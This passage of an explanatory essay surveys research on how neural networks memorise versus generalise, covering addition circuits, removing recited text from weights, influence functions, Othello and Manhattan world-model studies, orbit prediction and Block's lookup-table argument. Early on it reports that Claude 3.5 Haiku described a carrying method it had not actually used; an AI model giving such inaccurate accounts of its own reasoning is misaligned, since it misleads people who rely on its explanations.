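The researchers checked this by suppressing individual features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The explanation is therefore roughly right but incomplete. The second network also reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain how the model decides which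 earlier parts of the text to use.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This school method is mathematically correct, but the model had not used it. The researchers found the same two paths active in that conversation, with no sign of carrying. The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

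This also weakens Chiang's argument from GPT-3's apparent failure to carry the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry here either, yet its method gives the right answer. The lack of a carrying step therefore doesn't count against GPT-3, although its wrong answers do.

Memory and computation are hard to separate in this case. The model has memorised the last digit that each pair of digits gives, much as children memorise addition tables. Only 100 entries are needed to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model then combines this digit with an estimate it works out separately. The researchers describe the result as several heuristics working together rather than one coherent procedure.

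The memorised entries are also active outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was active again in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A fixed list of worked sums wouldn't be much use here, because the model first has to detect that the text calls for addition.

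### Whether the small network knows what a number is

It seems odd to say that the small network understands addition. It has never counted anything, and its 113 symbols could just as well stand for the teeth of a gearwheel. Its circles don't even place the numbers in their usual order. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, not 36 and 38.

But this order isn't part of addition modulo 113. Multiplying every number in the table by 8 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113 keeps all the sums correct. For example, 100 + 50 = 37 becomes 9 + 61 = 70. The training data therefore don't determine whether 38 or 45 comes after 37, and the network can add correctly without that information. The data do contain a pattern of how the symbols combine, and the network has captured all of it.

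Beckmann and Queloz count the change as a step from rote memorisation to "principled understanding", because the network has found the principle that connects the separate facts. This description is fair if it covers only modular addition, where the network has a robust ability and demonstrably uses an internal model. The network doesn't connect its symbols with quantities in the world, so it doesn't understand number in that sense and couldn't, for example, use its skill to share out 37 apples.

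Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding is less elegant than the small network's, but its number symbols are at least somewhat better connected to the things people use numbers for, if only through text. It applies the same arithmetic to minutes, prices and years of publication.

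## Removing recited text from a language model's weights

As the small network learned to add, weight decay removed its memorised answers. A full language model uses the same weights to recite some texts and to work out other answers. If recitation depends on particular parts of those weights, researchers could delete those parts and see what the model can still do.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried removing recited text from the weights of OLMo 2 7B, whose training data are public. They chose what to delete based on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

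### Sharp for one text, flat for many

Suppose someone nudges one weight up or down and watches the model's loss on a text. If the loss barely changes, it is flat in that direction. If it climbs steeply either way, it is sharply curved. A direction can also be a fixed mixture of many weights that change together. When the loss is at a low point, a small step of size s has this effect:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × s²

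Earlier research found that the loss on a memorised text tends to curve sharply in some direction, because exact recall depends on precise weight values and a small change can spoil it. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses this sharpness to find which regions of a picture an image generator has memorised.

Averaging curvature over many texts reverses the ranking. In an invented sample of 1,000 texts, one is a memorised poem. The loss on the poem has a curvature of 100 in the direction that stores it, but the other 999 texts don't use that direction, so its average curvature is 0.1. The direction used for grammar has a curvature of 5 for every text, so its average is also 5. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore destroy many separate memories and leave grammar intact.

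### The edit and its results

Nobody can calculate the curvature of every direction in a network this large, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a grid of weights W, they recorded the signals that enter it (a) and the gradients at its output (g), which measure how sensitive the loss is to each output. They averaged these over about 20 million tokens:

A = average of aaᵀ

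G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors of A, written v, are separate patterns of input, and each has an eigenvalue μ that measures how strong the pattern usually is. The eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ of G do the same for the gradients. Each pairing of an output pattern with an input pattern gives one component of W:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

estimated curvature of a component = λᵢμⱼ

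A component therefore has high curvature if texts often send strong signals through it and the loss is sensitive to its output. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together make up 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues edited two weight grids in each of three layers of a 32-layer model. Ranking the components doesn't require a list of memorised texts, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

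To test recitation, the researchers collected passages that the model had memorised, gave it 64 tokens of each and checked whether it produced exactly the next 48. They also had it supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations. The table compares these results with scores on other tasks.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |
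| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Working out whether someone is telling the truth | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

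The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so the average surprisal rose by about a quarter of a bit per token.

A rival method, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorised passages. It cut recitation of similar passages to 6%, but the model still completed 60% of the quotations, which weren't on the list. The curvature edit suppressed many memorised texts without being given such a list. So did a simpler edit that ignored curvature and removed the components that contribute least to the weight grid. After that edit, the model still recited 3.0% of the passages and completed 17.5% of the quotations. Success at suppressing recitation is therefore weak evidence for the curvature explanation.

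The edited model still remembered some of the text it could no longer recite exactly. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote that the Dursleys lived in Privet Drive and were "proud to say that they", but it placed the street in London. It also still recited the preamble to the US Constitution. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average run of exactly matching tokens doubled from about 6.6 to 13.3. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect further training could bring some back. In some cases the edit seems to have turned verbatim memorisation into lossy memorisation, which a test for exact copies would count as a complete success.

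### Why arithmetic fell with recall

Logical puzzles involve new combinations of statements, so it isn't surprising that the model's performance on them survived the edit. But some of the puzzle scores are weak evidence of this. On a task about tracking three swapped objects, the model scored 35% before the edit, when guessing would give about 33%, so it had almost no ability for the edit to remove. The true-or-false expressions and the questions about who is telling the truth are better evidence, because the model did well on them before the edit.

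The loss of arithmetic is harder to explain. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and correctly got 80 and 160. When adding 20, 80 and 160, the original model correctly answered 260, but the edited one answered 220.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may need specialised directions that few other tasks use. Research on how models add gives some support to both. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the last digit of the sum for each pair of digits, whereas the small network that learned modular addition had a general method.

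The edit can't distinguish these explanations, because a general method can also have low average curvature. Suppose ten of the 1,000 invented texts contain sums, and a perfect method of addition has a curvature of 5 for each of them and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.05, half that of the memorised poem. The edit would delete the method before the poem, even though the method works for sums the model has never seen.

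The results for different kinds of facts also suggest that the edit separates components by how widely texts use them. The edit hardly affected scores on questions about a country's largest city, which come up often, but it cut scores on rarer questions about who runs which company by 78%, even though both kinds of fact have to be memorised. Rare facts may also be easier to lose because models learn them less well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. In their main comparison of 16 models, a model's size and how often a topic appears in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall.

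Comparing the edit's effect on common and rare sums might settle the question about arithmetic. If the model stores sums one by one, the edit should do the least damage to those that appear most often in the training data, as it did with common facts. If the edit damages a general method of adding, accuracy should fall about equally on common and rare sums.

Other researchers now use flat directions to add knowledge as well as remove it. *CrispEdit* (2026) describes how to change facts in a model while avoiding highly curved directions, to preserve the model's other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines both learning and unlearning to flat directions. This makes sense whether the flat directions contain memories or rarely used skills, because changing either affects the model's behaviour on few other texts.

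### One direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference in a model's activity instead of its weights. They used four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of their questions called for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and others for memory, such as the capital of the USA. They recorded the activity at the end of each question and calculated:

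r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. The two groups of questions separated along this direction in several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

The researchers then added a multiple of r to the models' activity while the models answered questions. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning questions of the MMLU-Pro exam from 29.2% to 44.7%. Pushing it the other way raised its score on the memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Most of the other gains were much smaller, and a few were zero, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of the push on separate questions.

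The results look more like a sliding scale than the switch the title suggests. GPT-4o, another language model, rated how much reasoning each exam question needed. For Llama 3 8B, these ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with each question's position along r, and programming tasks fell near the middle.

The ratings describe what a question seems to need, which may differ from how the model answers it. Hong and colleagues noticed that some maths problems fell on the memory side, and suspected that the models had seen them in training.

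Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the idea on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 400 questions matched for length. A single direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly, as good as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions of the activity. But a classifier that used only which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly. The direction may therefore largely reflect differences in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions.

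Nabi also examined a version of the model after reinforcement learning on maths. A newly calculated direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine with the old direction was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. So a direction found in one version of a model may not work for controlling the next. Nabi didn't intervene on the model's activity, so the best evidence that the direction affects answers still comes from Hong and colleagues.

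### Tracing answers to training documents

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to find out which training documents an answer depends on. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

change in the answer's loss ≈ −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document, ∇f is the gradient of the loss on the answer, and H is the curvature of the training loss. Researchers often approximate H with K-FAC or a refinement of it. A negative result means the document made the answer more probable.

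Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

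The researchers did find steps of the calculation for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked below the 500 most influential. The influential documents more often demonstrated a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included code and textbook problems that calculate a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas different factual questions mostly relied on different documents.

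Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support the opposite conclusion, because they examined only a sample of the training data and the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers think this is unlikely for simple sums with small numbers, and the relevance of the top documents supports this view.

Recent work suggests that facts depend less neatly on particular documents than this contrast implies. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support certain facts. They then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences, using only facts that a model learned when the sentences were present. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In one test on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% named only one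 half.

This could be a failure of the method, but removing the supporting sentences also had little effect. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts that its training data covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained further on Persian text. After the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, the model still got many of the facts right, though it may have known some of them from English. They had to remove all mentions of the subject to keep a fact reliably out of the Persian data.

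A model can get a fact right without having memorised it. For example, it might correctly guess from a person's Polish name that they were born in Warsaw. This is generalisation, even though the question looks like a test of memory.

The link between reasoning and particular documents is weaker still. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that required addition followed by multiplication. The training data contained these operations only in the opposite order. The researchers ranked blocks of text by how sensitive the model was to each. When they repeated the training with a different random start or other settings, this ranking changed almost completely, but the model remained most sensitive to the same kinds of text.

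The researchers also took a model that was just beginning to solve the problems and continued its training without worked examples. It then solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they instead removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the model may have learned the expected format from them as well as the arithmetic. For a skill like this, it makes more sense to look for the kind of text the model learned it from than for a particular document.

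### Two processes or a continuum

The clearest evidence that memorising and recognising are separable processes comes from image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained one on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. After their edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these photographs, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs also improved. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise what was in many of the mislabelled photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding that ability.

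Memorisation can also increase while performance on new questions stays the same. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained six kinds of language model on a mixture of the usual training loss and one that pushes a model harder towards confident predictions. The training data included 50 questions from each of five benchmarks. As they increased the share of the second loss, every kind of model did better on the questions it had seen, while accuracy on unseen questions remained stable.

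These experiments separate the two processes cleanly because the researchers decided in advance which items a model could only memorise. Ordinary answers often mix them, as in the sheep problem. Even plain recall can take several steps. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models answer factual questions better when they write out their reasoning first, although this reasoning rarely contains a logical argument. Much of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers still improved when it was given those facts with its reasoning turned off.

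A continuum therefore describes language models better than a division into two processes, although the extremes are very different. The curvature results show this most directly, with components ranging from those that help with a single text to those that help with nearly all texts. But this isn't a scale from memory to understanding, because a sound method for a rare kind of problem would be near the single-text end, along with a memorised poem, and a passage that appears everywhere might look like a general skill.

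## Game boards, city streets and orbits: whether a predictor models what it predicts

A list of moves in a board game records what happened on the board, as Brahe's table recorded the planets. A network could learn to continue such lists by picking up habits in the way people play, or by keeping track of the board. Researchers have studied this with networks trained on games of Othello, taxi routes through Manhattan and the orbits of planets. In each case they know the actual board, street map or law of gravity and can compare it with what the network has learned.

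Researchers often describe what they are looking for as a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes growing agreement that this means an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, such as the colour of every disc on the board. This definition is weaker than that of an internal model in the full sense, because a network might contain such a representation and never use it to predict anything.

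### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Researchers look for these representations with probes. At each layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, x. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, has a weight for each of these numbers, w, and one extra number, b:

score = w · x + b

A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activations by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. A positive score might mean "there is a black disc on E6". Researchers adjust the weights and the constant using positions where they know the answer, then test the probe on new positions. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

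A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but that alone can mean very little. In Othello the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any activity that preserved the list of moves. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run the same probes on an untrained network for comparison. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection. A classifier could find the jet streams in a climate simulation even if no variable in it stands for a jet stream, and nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams.

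A network may not use information even when a probe can read it very easily, so researchers also intervene, as in the Maxi example. In Othello, they change the network's activity so that the probe reads a square as white instead of black, then check whether the network predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out the colours requires following every capture.

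In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares formed a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

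To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't repeating memorised games.

Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. The best non-linear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. Li and colleagues then altered the model's activity until the probe's output matched a board with one disc's colour changed. They took as many of the model's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted every illegal move included and every legal one left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged.

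They also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, and the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors. No training game could have contained these boards, so the model can't have stored continuations for them. This is the best evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the board.

That representation turned out to be simpler. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, since the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity, with an average of 0.10 errors. The jet-stream objection is much weaker here because such simple methods can both read and change the board.

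Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions in the activity that represent neighbouring squares lie close together, forming a rough map of the board. This is weaker evidence. They acknowledge that Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the pattern without a trained model, and they didn't test whether the model uses it.

Later work found similar representations in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* cites comparable results for chess.

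But the Othello model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the model often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the model seems to use both methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe later research that found very local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and the neighbouring squares have particular contents. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares near the end.

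### A taxi driver with an impossible map

How often a network makes legal moves can be a poor test of whether it has the right model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random has no model of the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of possible positions.

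They proposed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and the driver has the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The test compares whole continuations, so it can expose differences that appear only many turns later.

The researchers applied it to networks trained on directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes after the researchers had randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and some from random wandering.

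The table shows how the networks did on these tests. For the last three columns, the researchers replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the driver had met a detour. The percentages in the headings are the chance of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current corner | Same-corner test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% | Valid routes, 10% | Valid routes, 50% |
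|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that weren't in its training data. But with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of its routes failed. Its training examples averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour at that rate. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined nearly every route in which it occurred.

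Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' directions implied. Their method added a false street only when no real street could account for a turn. The map for the network trained on random routes still had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers inserted random mistakes into correct directions at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. So the network's errors weren't just random mistakes made with a correct map.

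These results show that good directions, and even a successful probe, don't guarantee a coherent map. The probe identified the driver's location 91% of the time, but the network trained on shortest routes didn't reliably use that information to determine which turns were possible.

But the same-corner test is strict, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as a complete failure. The network trained on random routes passed only half the time, yet it still coped when it faced detours at half of all turns, so an imperfect map can evidently be good enough for most driving.

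Its training data probably explain the difference. Shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random wandering covers the whole city. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested Li and colleagues' Othello models. The model trained on random games scored 98% on the equivalent test, while a version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored zero. With a 10% chance of a random move at each turn, the championship model completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. So the famous result about the Othello board holds best for a model trained on a huge number of random games.

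### Orbits without gravity

A network can also have a model that works for one task but is useless for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws, which apply to far more than the paths of planets.

A network with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the next positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet would stay where it was.

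The researchers then fine-tuned the network to give the force on a planet instead of its position. By Newton's law, this is:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the researchers included two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Within one orbit only the distance changes, so a system that had learned the law could calculate the other forces.

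The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the network's answers for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered the correct law from its answers all five times.

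The safer conclusion is that the network hadn't organised its information about orbits in a way that made forces easy to learn. Saying that it contained five laws of gravity would go too far, because a search program will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, and it tends to find strange ones when no simple law fits.

The network also did not need to model forces to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough. A network that had learned to fit ellipses would fail this test and still have a good model of how planets move. But Vafa and colleagues also have broader evidence. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on small sets of examples, each with a different simple quantity calculated from the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The copies often gave similar answers for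 very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. All three models' training data had covered Newton's law, so the results suggest that they failed to recognise where it applied. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and more capable models have since replaced all three.

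Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how its designers had set it up. The designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned how the bins were ordered. In its internal map of space, a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud of points. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

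They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses. To get forces, the researchers had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

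The gap between the planet's last two positions gives its speed and direction, and gravity gives its acceleration. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve. With only the most recent positions, it has to use something like this calculation, and Liu and colleagues report that such networks developed representations of force.

This shows that the original failure wasn't inevitable for this kind of network. It's less clear evidence that networks can discover physics, because the researchers knew that Newton's laws depend only on the recent past and designed the network accordingly. More generally, two networks can both predict orbits well even if one continues a curve and the other calculates a force.

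### The Othello board on a new task

Vafa and colleagues also gave Othello networks new tasks. They took small sets of boards, assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks to predict a board's label from a list of moves leading to it. Different lists that lead to the same board should get the same label. A transformer that had learned Othello did no better at this than one that had never seen the game.

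The networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting moves.

But learning Othello did help with more natural questions about the board. In judging which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that hadn't. These results are compatible with those from the probes, because the network has information about the board and uses it to choose moves, but that information isn't equally available for every other purpose.

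### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three levels of understanding, each of which builds on the one below.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description in another language or a photograph. The pattern responded most strongly to that bridge and only weakly to similar ones. When the researchers forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. As in the Othello work, this intervention shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

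At the next level, understanding the state of the world means connecting such concepts into facts. A model may link the bridge with San Francisco through fixed weights, or it may update its representation as things change, as the Othello model does after each capture. This difference helps tell understanding from memory, because only updating gives the model something it couldn't have stored in advance. A fixed link is a memorised fact, even if the model can express it in many ways.

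The highest level is principled understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz credit to the small network that adds by going round circles, because it found a rule that connects many facts. They also mention a simpler mechanism that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, this mechanism helps the model follow a later "Michael" with "Jordan". It also works on random tokens, so it can't depend on stored names. They don't count it as principled understanding, because it connects no facts.

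The levels let us ask what a model understands about a given subject, and by what means. But they describe the best mechanisms researchers have found, and Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model is a "motley mix" of good mechanisms and shallow ones. They cite research in which a model had a mechanism that correctly followed the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms outweighed it when the premises were implausible.

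### Many local rules

The 2.9 million shortest routes in the taxi network's training data could cover at most 14% of the about 21 million ways to choose a start and a destination from 4,580 intersections. The network still found the shortest route for nearly all the new pairs on which the researchers tested it, so it wasn't looking up stored routes. But it also had no single map that it could use after a wrong turn.

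It may have had something in between, many rules that each work in a limited area. A visitor without a map might learn a few rules for each corner, such as "to get downtown from here, turn left", and follow them one after another to complete journeys that nobody has demonstrated. But the rules come from efficient journeys, so they don't help on a street that no efficient journey would use.

Some of these rules may be memorised fragments. Routes to Times Square from two neighbouring corners are mostly the same, so a network could handle a new starting point by joining a memorised route partway along. This would be both lossy memorisation and generalisation, like the images that blend several stored examples.

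Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis generalises this idea. He thinks deep learning systems often understand their subjects, but that their understanding differs from the scientific ideal in three ways. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, such as distance and mass. They don't explicitly derive complicated facts from simpler ones. And their skill is spread over many fragments, each locally reliable, with few unifying principles.

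Freeborn illustrates the last point with a network that learned the shape of an imaginary landscape with a central peak, ripples and a crater, all defined by a short formula. The network had only 697 parameters and trained on 262,144 points, so it couldn't have stored them one by one. Like many networks, it was built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network can only produce flat pieces joined at the edges, so it covered the hills with small flat panels, as a computer game does, rather than finding the formula. Each panel was right for its own neighbourhood, including points that weren't in the training data.

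This illustrates local rules well, but the mathematics doesn't prove the hypothesis. The network that adds by going round circles contains the same kind of units, but its parts work together as a single method. Whether a network's understanding is fractured depends on how its parts work together, which researchers have to find out case by case.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can produce good output even when its internal structure is disordered. They compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture, one evolved through an open-ended search and the other trained in the ordinary way. The evolved networks had a fairly tidy structure, but the trained ones tended to split a single regularity across unrelated parts and to mix up features that should be separate. For example, a tidy network can draw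 both halves of a symmetrical face with one mechanism, whereas a disordered one may draw each half separately, so that the halves match only because they matched in the training picture. The difference shows up in the output only when somebody tries to change the face. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits their ability to generalise and keep learning, but their experiments don't show this.

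Local rules can be few and broad or many and narrow, so no sharp line separates them from a unified model. The Othello model trained on random games comes close to one, despite its shortcuts late in the game, while the taxi network trained on shortest routes is much further away. More varied training seems to move a network closer to a unified model.

Testing a network on new examples of the usual kind won't show whether it models the domain or relies on local rules, because local rules handle those examples well. Changing the conditions, as with the detours, is a better test, but a large enough collection of rules may cover the changed conditions too. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one can't tell, even from broad success, whether a model relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones.

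## Block's conversational lookup table and the limits of behavioural tests

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme case of broad success with a shallow mechanism. He imagined a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but only looks up stored replies.

Block was arguing against the idea, which grew out of the Turing test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else, which is why much of his argument also applies to understanding.

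### A reply for every conversation

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time and money goes through every remark a judge could start with and writes one sensible reply to each. They then go through everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each, and continue until the tree of conversations covers the full hour. To keep the replies consistent, they always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

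Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. It has a sensible reply even to questions that no judge asks, so it has the full capacity that the definition requires. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it with a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The argument doesn't depend on the programmers, though. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple.

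Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process doesn't have to be like a human's, since Martians might reason differently and still be intelligent. But some processes, such as looking up every reply, are too simple to count as intelligent.

Not everyone accepts this. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) argues that the table might be intelligent. If researchers ever write a program that models a human mind, another program could compute in advance the first one's replies in every conversation and store them in a table. McDermott regards this table as an optimised version of the first program, and thinks that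 anyone who credits that program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

A printed table of logarithms is produced by calculation but doesn't calculate anything, and Blockhead may likewise lack the intelligence used to build it. Whether or not we call it intelligent, Blockhead retrieves every reply from memory and can't respond once a conversation runs past the one hour its table covers.

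### Counting the entries

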